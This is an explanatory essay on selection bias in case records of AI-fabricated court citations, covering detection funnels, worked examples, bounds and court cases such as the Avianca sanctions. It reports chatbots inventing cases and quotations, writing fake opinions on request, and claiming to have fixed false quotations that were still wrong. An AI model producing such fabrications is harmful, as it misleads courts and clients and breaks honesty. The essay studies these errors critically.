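# Selection bias in case records of AI errors and fabrications

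## What a record of caught errors contains and how a case enters it

AI chatbots sometimes refer to court cases, papers and quotations that do not exist. Lawyers, researchers and public bodies keep lists of these errors. Each list holds only the errors that somebody noticed, blamed on AI and wrote down, so it does not measure how often AI systems go wrong. If some errors are more likely than others to be recorded, the listed cases will differ systematically from the full set, which is called *selection bias*.

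*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a decision that no court ever issued, is one of the best-known errors on any such list. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes how it came to be recorded. Lawyers at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman were fighting a motion to dismiss their client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. They used ChatGPT because, they said, their research subscription gave them poor access to federal precedent. Their filing cited *Varghese* and at least five other invented decisions. When Avianca's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the Levidow lawyers at first stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and the ruling now has an entry in Charlotin's database.

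The citation could have gone unrecorded at several points. Most simply, a lawyer could have looked up the case, found nothing and deleted the citation without anyone else hearing of it.

An error may also go uncaught because nobody checks. *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case in which a local lawyer signed a brief containing two citations to nonexistent cases and admitted that she had not verified its authorities. The City's filings also cited invented cases, so each side had reason to look harder at the other's work than at its own. The court did find out, but the episode gives some idea of how far a false citation can get when people trust it without checking.

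A reader who finds that a cited case doesn't exist may assume the citation is a typing error. The lawyer Eric Nwaubani offered the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit roughly that explanation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit Publicly Admonishes Lawyer for "Citations to Nonexistent Judicial Opinions"* (2026). He denied using generative AI and said he had meant to cite *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden*, not *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Jackson*, as his brief had it. Two more nonexistent cases in his reply brief made this hard to believe, and the court admonished him. If there had been only one bad citation, the court might have accepted his explanation. Some bad citations really are slips. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, published a notice reminding lawyers to check their filings, and cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), on bankruptcy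 appeals, when it apparently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on attorney discipline. The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* reported that the mistake was still on the court's website more than two years later, and found no evidence that AI was involved.

The last way an error can stay out of the record is by being corrected privately. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) gives an example from Louisiana, where a law clerk spotted fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. The public knows about the clerk's catch only because the fix failed.

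### What counts as an error, and what to divide by

A *fabrication* is AI output that presents something non-existent as real, such as an invented case, quotation or paper. Many sources call it a hallucination. A *misrepresentation* cites a real source for something the source does not say.

The number of fabricated citations in a record depends on the definition of fabrication. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reprints a ruling in which the New York magistrate judge Gabriel Gorenstein defined it narrowly. He counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case was not at the location the lawyer cited and had nothing to do with her point. He left out wrong page numbers, wrong case names, and real cases on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised,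 although he thought the mischaracterisations "grossly misleading" and perhaps worth a separate sanction. Another judge could read the same briefs and reach a higher number by including the mischaracterised cases, without either judge being wrong.

A single entry can also cover many errors. Charlotin's entry for the Avianca case records ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

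His database is a *case record*, a collection of individual errors that people noticed and wrote down. The contents of such a record depend on two probabilities. The *detection probability* is the chance that someone notices a given error. The *inclusion probability* is the chance that the error passes every stage from being noticed to being entered in the record. It cannot be higher than the detection probability and is usually much lower.

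*Exposure* is the amount of AI use in which an error could have occurred. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it for AI harms in general as the opportunity for harm to occur. They point out that a raw count of incidents mixes exposure with people's readiness to report and the frequency of harm per unit of use. An *error rate* is errors divided by exposure, and it means little without its unit. If ten briefs have twenty references each, and the only invented references are two in one brief, the rate is 1% per reference and 10% per brief. A case record includes only some of the errors and does not measure exposure.

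The missing part of the numerator is the harder problem. An error that nobody notices passes for a correct citation, so it produces no complaint or ruling for a database editor to find. Suppose a record holds 100 cases. We would expect that number if AI systems made 200 such errors and each had a 50% chance of inclusion, but also if they made 10,000 and each had a 1% chance. We can't tell which is true from that record alone, however closely we read its entries. A second, separate search can help, because the overlap between the two searches gives some information about what both missed (statisticians call this method *capture-recapture*).

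Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded incidents as a lower bound on the true total. They argue that underreporting is so widespread that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound. That seems right for harms as a whole. The bound is a little less reliable for AI fabrications in particular, because some recorded errors may have been made by people. Charlotin says that he includes some judicial decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

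### Six stages between an error and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. They were describing AI harms in general, but the filters apply reasonably well to invented citations.

| Stage | What has to happen | The *Varghese* citation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and people are able to detect it | Avianca's lawyers and the court challenged it |
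| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | The lawyers' use of ChatGPT came to light |
| Recording | Someone makes a record of it, and the record survives | Judge Castel named it in his opinion |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The ruling became a landmark that later decisions discuss |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Charlotin entered the ruling |
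| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A court had found that a party relied on invented material |

Their detection stage requires only that the harm be detectable. This is nearly always true for citations, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case. But people don't always check, so from here on "detection" means that somebody actually noticed the harm.

*Varghese* passed through all six filters fairly easily. An order that the federal judge Henry Wingate issued in Mississippi on 20 July 2025 did so less easily. It named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the state law at issue and referred to cases that did not appear to exist. The errors were detected within two days, when the state's lawyers asked for a clarification, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. Attributing the errors to AI took much longer. When The Volokh Conspiracy covered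 the affair in *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025), AI was only a plausible guess. In an order of 1 August, Wingate called the mistakes "clerical". In October, in answer to questions from Senator Charles Grassley, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had drafted the order with the AI tool Perplexity, and that the draft had skipped the usual review.

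The error could also have gone unrecorded. Wingate had removed the faulty order from public view because he did not want anyone to cite it in future cases. It remained available as an exhibit because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a motion. In a less publicized dispute, where nobody had reason to save a copy, the evidence could have disappeared before anyone asked about AI.

The replacement order also still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Journalists at Mississippi Today reported this within days. Yet Wingate later incorporated the order into a preliminary injunction, and the Fifth Circuit's October 2026 opinion presented the false citation as something that emerged at oral argument. The conservative site Hot Air quotes the opinion at length in *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). An error can therefore be caught and published while the people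 who most need to know about it keep relying on it.

At a later stage, whether a case is recorded depends on a small number of volunteers. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of submitted incidents, as it stood in May 2024. Reporting was voluntary and unrewarded, and the seven most active submitters accounted for more than 70% of the incidents. What those few people happened to read must have affected the contents of the collection a good deal.

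### Which cases get through

Some kinds of case pass these filters easily. Mengesha and colleagues give the examples of a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a public statement from the company, and a fatal self-driving car collision that a regulator investigates. Such events are sudden and dramatic, they plainly involve AI, and the victims or their families can make themselves heard in English.

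At the other end, they imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. The harm is real but thinly spread. No single claimant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. Between these extremes are cases that people detect but that stall at attribution or disclosure, such as algorithmic bias claims that have to be litigated.

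*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classifies 499 publicly reported incidents and warns that the set is probably not representative of real harms in scope or frequency. One reason is that the two databases it drew on define an incident as a single event, so they would exclude a harm that builds up over months or years, such as the gradual loss of critical thinking, even if someone detected it.

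Losses compound across the six stages. Suppose there are 1,000 errors and 70% of those reaching each stage get through it (the numbers are invented). After detection 700 remain, then 490, 343, 240 and 168, and about 118 enter the record, or roughly 12% (0.7 to the sixth power). This calculation holds even if the stages aren't independent, as long as each percentage refers only to the errors that reached that stage.

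Even a detected error may not enter the record. If checkers noticed every error but the other five stages stayed at 70%, the chance of inclusion would rise from 12% to only about 17%. Modest differences at each stage also compound. A type of error that passes each stage 90% of the time has a 53% chance of inclusion, more than four times the original 12%.

In practice the stages won't have equal pass rates, and who notices the error probably matters as much as whether anyone does. A judge who spots a false citation can attribute, record and publish it in a single ruling, but the Louisiana clerk who spotted one in a draft had no reason to tell anybody outside the firm.

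### The main kinds of record, and what can check them

Records of court decisions, like Charlotin's, list rulings that deal with AI-invented material. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on missing legal authority, reports that one public tracker had reached 2,203 court matters by October 2026. News-based incident databases, chiefly the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, gather press reports of AI failures of all kinds. The OECD's entry *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026), for example, is listed alongside reports of deepfakes and car crashes. Lists of papers with invented references collect scholarly work in which a reader or software found citations that could not be traced to a source.

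All of these start from an error that someone caught, unlike audits and direct tests. An audit checks every item, or a random sample of items, in a defined body of text, whether or not anyone suspected a problem. This provides the denominator for an error rate, but an audit still misses errors that authors removed before publishing. Direct tests put a set of questions to a model and check all the answers. They catch errors before any user can delete them, but the researchers choose the questions, which may not resemble what people ask in practice.

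In experiments on error detection, researchers insert a known number of *planted errors* and count how many the checkers find. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) did this in *Who Checks the Citations?*, using five AI models to check 1,300 short excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could take several steps over each excerpt, caught 84.4% of the errors, but it was looking for them, and most readers of a brief are not.

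## How unequal detection changes what a record shows

In *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, the astronomer Arthur Eddington (1939) imagined a scientist who studies ocean life by casting a net and examining the catch. The scientist concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures, which the net isn't suited to catching. The scientist answers that whatever the net can't catch isn't fish.

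Eddington sympathized with the scientist because he thought physicists were right to ignore claims that no observation could test. But errors missing from a case record of AI errors can still be detected. A researcher can audit every citation in a thousand briefs and find false ones that no judge noticed. Those errors matter too, since a false citation that nobody catches may do more harm than one that a court throws out.

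Later in the story, a more tactful onlooker points out that the scientist could have found the two-inch rule by examining the net instead of the fish. Examining the net would not support the rule about gills, which any future catch might refute. We can similarly ask whether we could have predicted a pattern in a case record just from knowing how people compile the record. Every entry in Charlotin's database involves an error that came up in a legal proceeding. Future entries will too, because he collects nothing else, so this pattern is not evidence about AI. Most patterns are harder to explain. If most of the entries in a record are invented cases, AI systems may mostly invent cases, or invented cases may just be the easiest errors to catch.

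### The share formula

Suppose AI errors come in several types. Write pᵢ for the true share of type i among all errors, and πᵢ for its inclusion probability (π is only a label here and has nothing to do with circles). On average, the share of type i in the record will be:

recorded share of type i = pᵢπᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼπⱼ

The numerator is the fraction of all errors that are of type i and enter the record. The denominator adds up this fraction for every type, which gives the fraction of all errors that enter the record. This is the average inclusion probability.

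Here is an example with 1,000 errors. The numbers are made up, but the order of the inclusion probabilities is plausible because anyone can expose an invented case by searching for it and finding nothing, while exposing a misrepresentation requires reading and understanding the real case.

| Type of error | Errors made | True share | Inclusion probability | Recorded cases | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
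| Invented cases | 200 | 20% | 50% | 100 | 62.5% |
| False quotations | 200 | 20% | 15% | 30 | 18.75% |
| Misrepresentations | 600 | 60% | 5% | 30 | 18.75% |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | 16% (average) | 160 | 100% |

Invented cases make up a fifth of the errors but nearly two thirds of the record. Misrepresentations are three times as common as invented cases but appear in the record less than a third as often. This skew could lead to bad policy. For example, a court that relied on the record might order lawyers to confirm that every case they cite exists, which would do nothing about the other 800 errors.

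Dividing a type's inclusion probability by the average gives the factor by which the record distorts that type's share. For invented cases the factor is 50/16, so the record overstates their share about threefold. For misrepresentations it is 5/16, so the record shows only about a third of their true share. Low inclusion probabilities do not distort the mix as long as they are equal. If every type had a 1% chance of inclusion, the record would be tiny, but its proportions would be right on average.

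The recorded share of one type of error also depends on how easily people catch the other types. Suppose courts adopted software that found every invented case, and each one entered the record. The record would then hold 200 invented cases, 30 false quotations and 30 misrepresentations. The recorded share of misrepresentations would fall from 19% to 12%, even though AI systems made as many as before and checkers caught as many.

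### Why the record alone cannot give the true mix

The example calculated the record from the true numbers. A reader of a real record has to infer the true numbers from the record, and many different sets of numbers could have produced it. Each scenario below produces exactly the same 160 entries.

| Type of error | Recorded cases | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 100 | 200 errors at 50% | 500 errors at 20% | 125 errors at 80% |
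| False quotations | 30 | 200 errors at 15% | 150 errors at 20% | 300 errors at 10% |
| Misrepresentations | 30 | 600 errors at 5% | 150 errors at 20% | 3,000 errors at 1% |
| Total | 160 | 1,000 errors | 800 errors | 3,425 errors |

Invented cases are the main problem in Scenario B, where the record gives the right proportions, but they are less than 4% of all errors in Scenario C. The record is consistent with any true mix that includes at least some errors of each recorded type. To make a mix fit, we set each type's inclusion probability in proportion to its recorded share divided by its true share, and scale the results so that none exceeds 100%.

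In statistics, this is a missing-data problem. According to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026), researchers can estimate the joint probability that an outcome takes a certain value and that they observe it, which corresponds to p × π in a case record. But when the chance of observing an outcome depends on the outcome itself, they generally can't separate p from π, because they never see the missing outcomes.

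A bigger record would not solve this problem. Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that problems of this kind are fundamentally different from having too small a sample. Ten times as many entries, collected in the same way, would make the 62.5% estimate for invented cases among recorded errors more precise, but we would still not know whether such cases make up 4% or 60% of all errors.

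### Weighting each case by its chance of inclusion

If we knew each error's probability of inclusion, π, we could correct the distortion by counting each recorded case as 1/π errors. A misrepresentation with a 5% chance of inclusion would count as 20, because on average 19 others go unrecorded for each one recorded. The weighted totals are 100/0.5 = 200 invented cases, 30/0.15 = 200 false quotations and 30/0.05 = 600 misrepresentations, the same numbers the example began with.

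This method, inverse probability weighting, works well for surveys in which the researchers drew the sample and so know each person's chance of selection. Case records aren't drawn this way, so the probabilities have to come from another source, such as experiments with planted errors.

Weighting cannot correct for errors that have no chance of inclusion. Suppose chatbots also give false legal advice to 400 people who never go to court. A record of court decisions will contain none of these errors, so there is nothing to weight (and 1/π would mean dividing by zero). The weighted total stays at 1,000 when the true number is 1,400, and nobody could discover the gap by studying the record. The remedy is to say that the estimate covers only errors in court filings.

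Some errors within a single type can also be impossible for checkers to detect. If 300 of the 600 misrepresentations concerned documents that no checker could open, and the other 300 had a 10% chance of inclusion, the record would still hold 30 misrepresentations. But a researcher who measured detection using only documents that checkers could open would get 10%, and would estimate 300 misrepresentations instead of 600.

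Very small probabilities of inclusion are nearly as troublesome as zero. If misrepresentations had a 2% chance of inclusion instead of 5%, the same 30 entries would represent 1,500 errors. Mistaken entries would also distort the estimate more. If one of the 30 was a mistake a lawyer made without AI, the weighting would add 50 AI errors that never happened, compared with 20 at 5%.

### Bounds on the number of errors

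We may be able to put limits on the inclusion probabilities even if we don't know their exact values. Suppose we are confident that the average inclusion probability is between 5% and 50%. Then, ignoring chance variation, 160 recorded cases imply between 320 (160/0.5) and 3,200 (160/0.05) errors.

The average chance of detection has to be taken over all errors, including the ones nobody saw. In the worked example that average is 16%, and 160/0.16 gives the correct total of 1,000. The average over the 160 *recorded* errors is 35%, because errors that are easy to catch are overrepresented in the record. Someone who mistakenly divided by 35% would estimate only 457 errors.

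Limits like these narrow down the mix of error types less than the total number of errors. If we know only that each type's inclusion probability is between 5% and 50%, the 30 recorded misrepresentations could represent 60 to 600 errors, the 30 false quotations could represent the same range, and the 100 invented cases could represent 200 to 2,000. The true share of misrepresentations could then be anywhere from 2% to 70%.

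Economists call this approach *partial identification*, and Molinari credits Charles Manski with pioneering it in 1989. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value. The researcher then reports the whole range of values that the data allow.

Suppose an auditor draws 100 briefs at random, manages to check 80 of them and finds false citations in eight. The 20 unchecked briefs might all be clean or all contain false citations, so between 8% and 28% of the 100 briefs have false citations. As *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, the width of such a range equals the share of the data that is missing, in this case 20 percentage points. The auditor could get a single figure of 10% by assuming that the unchecked briefs are like the checked ones,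 but that assumption may not be very credible, since lawyers whose citations are hard to check may differ from the rest.

Unlike the auditor, who knows that 20 briefs are missing, the editor of a case record doesn't know how many errors are missing. Unless we assume something about inclusion probabilities, the only upper limit on the range is the total amount of AI use.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* mentions that Cochran considered such ranges, called worst-case bounds, for surveys with missing data in 1953, but abandoned them because they were often so conservative. We can narrow a range by assuming more, but inferences lose credibility as their assumptions get stronger, a principle that *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes from Manski's 2003 book.

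In the worked example, suppose misrepresentations are the type least likely to enter the record. Their lowest possible true share then rises from 2% to about 19%, which is their recorded share. The record can't overstate the share of the type least likely to enter it, because that type's probability of inclusion can't be above the average. The assumption seems fairly safe, since finding a misrepresentation takes a checker more work than finding an invented case.

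Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest applying Manski's bounds to AI incident databases, which they think favour highly visible events. They point out that the bounds widen as the unreported fraction grows, but leave the calculation to future work. The results could be discouraging, because that fraction may be very large. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 2.4 million US conversations in 2024, chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm or failed to discourage them. They searched the AI Incident Database for the same year and found two matching incidents, both suicides. Their estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Still, it would have to be many thousands of times too high for two incidents to be a good guide to the total.

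Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the experts they consult give a plausible range that spans more than a factor of 100. This rule seems sensible for records of AI fabrications too. A range of 320 to 3,200 would pass, but only because the example assumed fairly tight limits on inclusion.

### False associations

Selection can also make two unrelated things look connected. The statistician Joseph Berkson gave the classic example in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). He considered a study that uses only hospital patients to test whether gallbladder disease and diabetes are associated. Either disease can bring someone to a hospital, so the patients don't represent the general population.

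*Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* works through a version of this example. Some patients are in hospital because of severe diabetes and have healthy gallbladders. Others have mild diabetes and are there because of gallbladder inflammation. Very few have both severe diabetes and gallbladder inflammation. A researcher who looked only at these patients could conclude that people with gallbladder inflammation tend to have milder diabetes. That conclusion would be misleading because most people with mild diabetes and healthy gallbladders are at home, and so are missing from the sample.

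The same thing can happen with AI errors. Suppose half of all errors are glaring and half are subtle, and half of each kind go to careful checkers and half to hasty ones. Out of 400 errors, each of the four combinations occurs 100 times. Suppose also that every checker catches glaring errors, only careful checkers catch subtle ones, and every error caught enters the record. The record will then be missing the 100 subtle errors that went to hasty checkers. Careful checkers will have caught all 100 of the subtle errors in the record, but only half of the 200 glaring ones.

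In the example, careful checkers do not attract subtle errors, though a reader of this record might conclude that they do. If specialist courts have more careful checkers than ordinary courts, the reader might also wrongly conclude that lawyers in specialist courts make subtler mistakes.

Real detection is never this clear-cut, but a weaker form of the effect remains. Suppose careful checkers catch 90% of glaring errors and 50% of subtle ones, while hasty checkers catch 60% and 5%.

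| | Careful checker | Hasty checker | Recorded errors that met a careful checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaring errors (100 for each kind of checker) | 90 recorded | 60 recorded | 60% |
| Subtle errors (100 for each kind of checker) | 50 recorded | 5 recorded | 91% |

The difference between 60% and 91% comes entirely from detection. It would disappear if careful checkers had the same relative advantage over hasty ones with both kinds of error, such as being twice as likely to catch either. Here they are 1.5 times as likely to catch a glaring error and ten times as likely to catch a subtle one.

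The effect can be large in real data. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes a 1979 test by Sackett, who used interviews with random samples of the general population. People with respiratory disease had nearly the same odds of locomotor disease (which affects movement) as people without it, with an odds ratio of 1.06. Among interviewees who had been in hospital in the previous six months, the ratio was 4.06. People with both diseases were more likely to go to hospital, so selection created a positive association, the opposite of the gallbladder example.

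Even the direction of an association can depend on the comparison group. Catalog of Bias also describes research on malaria and salmonella infection in children who came to hospital. When the researchers compared children who had salmonella with uninfected children, malaria seemed to protect against salmonella (odds ratio 0.4), but when they compared the same children with those who had other bacterial infections, malaria seemed to increase the risk (odds ratio 1.9).

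Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, raised the same concern about COVID-19 studies that relied on hospital patients, people who had taken a test, or volunteers. Selection doesn't distort every comparison, though. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* looked at the effect of limiting the healthy comparison group in a study of shoulder tendon tears to people who had been scanned. This made people with type 1 diabetes falsely seem less likely to have tears, but it did not bias the results for body mass index. So for each association in a case record, we have to ask whether both of the things it links affect the chance of inclusion.

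### What a record can establish anyway

A record can settle some questions even if we know nothing about the inclusion probabilities, the most basic being whether a kind of error happens at all. The *Varghese* ruling is enough to prove that ChatGPT can invent a court decision and then write the text of the opinion when a lawyer asks for it, however unusual the case was and however unlikely it was to come to light.

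For the same reason, one confirmed case refutes a claim that something never happens. If a company says that its research tool never invents court cases, one confirmed invention disproves the claim, which even a million correct citations could not have proved.

A record also gives a minimum count of cases, but only if every entry counted is real, separate from the others and due to AI. A minimum of 160 requires 160 such entries, while one is enough to show that an error occurs.

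Dividing a minimum count of errors by exposure, here the number of answers given, produces a minimum error rate. Suppose the company says instead that its tool invents a case in fewer than one in a million answers, and that the tool gave 20 million answers last year. By those figures, it invented fewer than 20 cases. If a record holds 50 sound reports of inventions by that tool in that year, the claim is false, whatever the inclusion probability. But a record can't show that a claimed error rate is too high. If a critic says that the tool invents a case in one answer out of ten, 50 recorded inventions are compatible with that, because the rest of the two million might have gone unnoticed.

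We learn much less from an absence of cases. If a type of error happened ten times and each instance independently had a 50% chance of being included, the chance of finding none in the record would be about one in a thousand. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of finding none would be about 90%. So an empty category is reassuring only if we have reason to think people would have caught and recorded such errors.

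### The defence of case reports in medicine

Doctors have long argued about a similar kind of evidence, the medical case report, which describes one patient or a few. Case reports have no denominator, and doctors often choose which patients to write about because something about them is unusual. Critics have complained that new ideas from case reports usually fail in later research, and that the reports do harm by drawing attention to the bizarre.

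Vandenbroucke's *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (2001) replied that the critics were judging case reports by the wrong standard. Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether a treatment works, but someone has to notice a new disease or an unexpected side effect before anyone can study it properly. In 1999, for example, doctors in New York recognised an outbreak of West Nile encephalitis from a few human patients and some sick crows. Rawlins's *Case reports* gives another example: the first sign that the drug thalidomide caused birth defects came in a letter to *The Lancet*.

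Vandenbroucke connected this with the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by proposing theories and trying to refute them. A surprising observation refutes something we believed and prompts a new conjecture, which researchers can then test. When other doctors collected case reports of ischaemic colitis (bowel inflammation due to poor blood supply) in young people, many of the patients were women who took oral contraceptives. A later study with a proper comparison group confirmed the link.

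Vandenbroucke cited a 1982 review of 47 anecdotal reports of drug side effects, which judged 35 of them (74%) "clearly correct" after further investigation. He found this record "amazingly good", although he knew of no attempt to repeat the study. However, the 74% figure doesn't measure how many real side effects went unreported.

Vandenbroucke acknowledged this limitation and described a rule of thumb from occupational medicine, the "rule of four". A doctor or agency usually discovers a workplace hazard spontaneously only if they see at least four cases within a fairly short time and the hazard makes the disease at least four times as likely. Smaller increases in risk, especially for common diseases, tend to go unnoticed until somebody monitors the whole population. If the same holds for AI errors, case records should be good at revealing new and startling failures but poor at revealing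 a 50% increase in a familiar one.

His best example of what can go wrong concerns aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow. In 1888, Paul Ehrlich described the first patient in the medical literature, a young pregnant woman, and pregnancy has been listed as a possible cause ever since. More reports of pregnant patients followed, but Vandenbroucke and three colleagues found surprisingly few, given how many women have been pregnant since 1888. They also found one series of consecutive young women with the disease, whom doctors had not selected for being pregnant, and the rate of pregnancy among them was not particularly worrying. This evidence, together with a new case series, led them to question the link. The general claim could have been wrong even if every individual report was accurate.

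Vandenbroucke advised anyone writing a case report to say exactly which belief the case contradicts. This would be good practice for reports of AI errors too. The Louisiana brief contradicts the belief that a chatbot can reliably repair false quotations once a person has pointed them out. One brief can't show how often such repairs fail, but researchers could test this by giving a chatbot a few hundred drafts with false quotations and checking every correction it makes.

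## What court decisions on AI fabrications record

Court decisions are probably the most detailed case reports of AI fabrications, because a judge who penalises someone for a false citation usually has to explain what is false about it. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, held 2,184 such decisions by 12 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

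### What the database admits

Charlotin normally records a decision only if the court makes more than a passing reference to AI use and finds or implies that a party relied on fabricated material. An accusation from the other side isn't enough. If the parties settle before the judge rules, or the judge ignores a false citation and decides the case on other grounds, he has nothing to enter. He calls his exception for decisions with unconfirmed AI use a judgment call. He also says that he does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings.

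A few early entries only loosely fit these rules. The Law Society Gazette reported a Manchester litigant's false citations in May 2023, but Charlotin notes that there may never have been a formal decision. An Australian appeal court found that a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities, but it could only guess that a program such as ChatGPT had helped him. A Brazilian electoral court fined a lawyer who had filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT. The database lists the fable as one fabricated exhibit, though it was hardly the kind of AI error that produced *Varghese*. Such entries barely affect the total of 2,184, but they would matter in a study of only the first few months.

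Charlotin invites readers to send him cases, and some entries credit whoever sent them. The Straits Times concluded that such a crowd-sourced list can't be definitive. Of the 1,600 cases listed in June 2026, 89% came from four countries: the United States (1,116), Canada (173), Australia (74) and Britain (59). Lawyers in these countries may use AI more than others do, or more carelessly. Their courts also rely heavily on precedent, which gives lawyers more reason to cite cases and chatbots more opportunities to invent them. And people who send cases to an English-language website are probably more likely to come across a ruling from Ohio than one from Poland. To compare error rates between countries, we would need to know how many AI-assisted filings each country's courts receive.

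Two other records give some idea of how much the number of recorded cases depends on who collects them. Westlaw and Lexis, the main US legal research services, attach a warning to any decision that cites fabricated authority. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a librarian counted the decisions with these warnings and compared the totals with Charlotin's US figures.

| Record, early June 2026 | Federal cases | State cases | Total |
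|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal counts are within about 10% of each other, but Westlaw has fewer than half as many state cases as Charlotin's database. Some of the gap may come from the counting, since Lexis was switching to a new warning that users could not yet search for. Many state trial court orders may also never reach the research services. Either way, a researcher would put the state courts' share of cases at 19% using Westlaw and 32% using Charlotin's database.

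We can't work out from the totals how many decisions all three records missed. Someone would first have to match the lists case by case and measure the overlap.

### Who catches a false citation

Opposing lawyers have the most obvious motive to look for fabrications. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case that the New York State Bar Association describes in *Beyond the Mirage*, they found that a defendant's brief contained 13 fake citations and invented quotations attributed to eight real cases. They told the court and suggested that ChatGPT or another AI model might be responsible.

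Opposing lawyers can also miss many errors at once. Sylvia Noland had lost an employment claim, and her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, used AI tools to draft her appeal. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated, although most of the cases existed. The defendants' lawyers had answered Noland's arguments without alerting the court to the false quotations. They seem to have learned of the problem only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain himself.

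The court fined Mostafavi $10,000 but gave the defendants none of the money, partly because they had not alerted the court to the fabrications. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025) treats this as a financial reason for lawyers to check each other's citations. If they do, courts will hear about more errors, even if the number filed does not rise.

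The judges probably also found it easier to notice a problem because the brief contained so many errors. Suppose a reader has a 5% chance of noticing each false quotation, independently of the others. The reader then has a 66% chance of noticing at least one in a brief with 21 (1 − 0.95²¹). In practice the chances aren't independent, because a reader who checks no quotations will miss all 21. Still, briefs with many errors are easier to catch, so the average recorded brief probably contains more errors than the average brief with errors.

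In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, the trial court missed citations to apparently nonexistent cases, and the wife pointed them out on appeal. Judge Watkins (2025) explains that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited seven such cases to the trial court. Two of them ended up in the court's order refusing to reopen the divorce. Lynch seems to have drafted that order herself, though the appeal court made no finding about how the cases got into it. Her reply on appeal ignored the wife's point and cited 15 cases, of which seven were fictitious and four were real but irrelevant. The appeal court threw out the order and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could.

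The wife had to ask for permission to appeal. If she had given up, or if the court had refused, the order would probably have stood, and nobody would have had a reason to look up the two cases. Judges' errors may be especially likely to go uncorrected, because the people best placed to notice them are the losing party's lawyers. Cronkite News (2025) describes another instance, in which the New Jersey federal judge Julien Xavier Neals withdrew an opinion after a lawyer told the court that the opinion contained fabricated quotations and misstated what earlier cases had held.

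Watkins suspected AI but had no direct evidence of it. According to a footnote to the opinion, 73% of the citations in Lynch's brief were bogus, a rate consistent with a general-purpose AI model because researchers had found such models wrong at least 75% of the time on questions about a court's core ruling. This is weak evidence because the 73% comes from one brief that stood out for being so bad, and the 75% from a test of a different task.

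### Why invented cases are easier to expose

Some errors in the *Noland* brief take much more work to find than others. One case it cited, *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, appears not to exist, which a checker could discover by searching for the name. Another, *Heckert v. MacDonald*, is real, but the brief quoted it as condemning "frivolous litigation tactics", and neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in it. To find that error, a checker has to open the case and search for the words.

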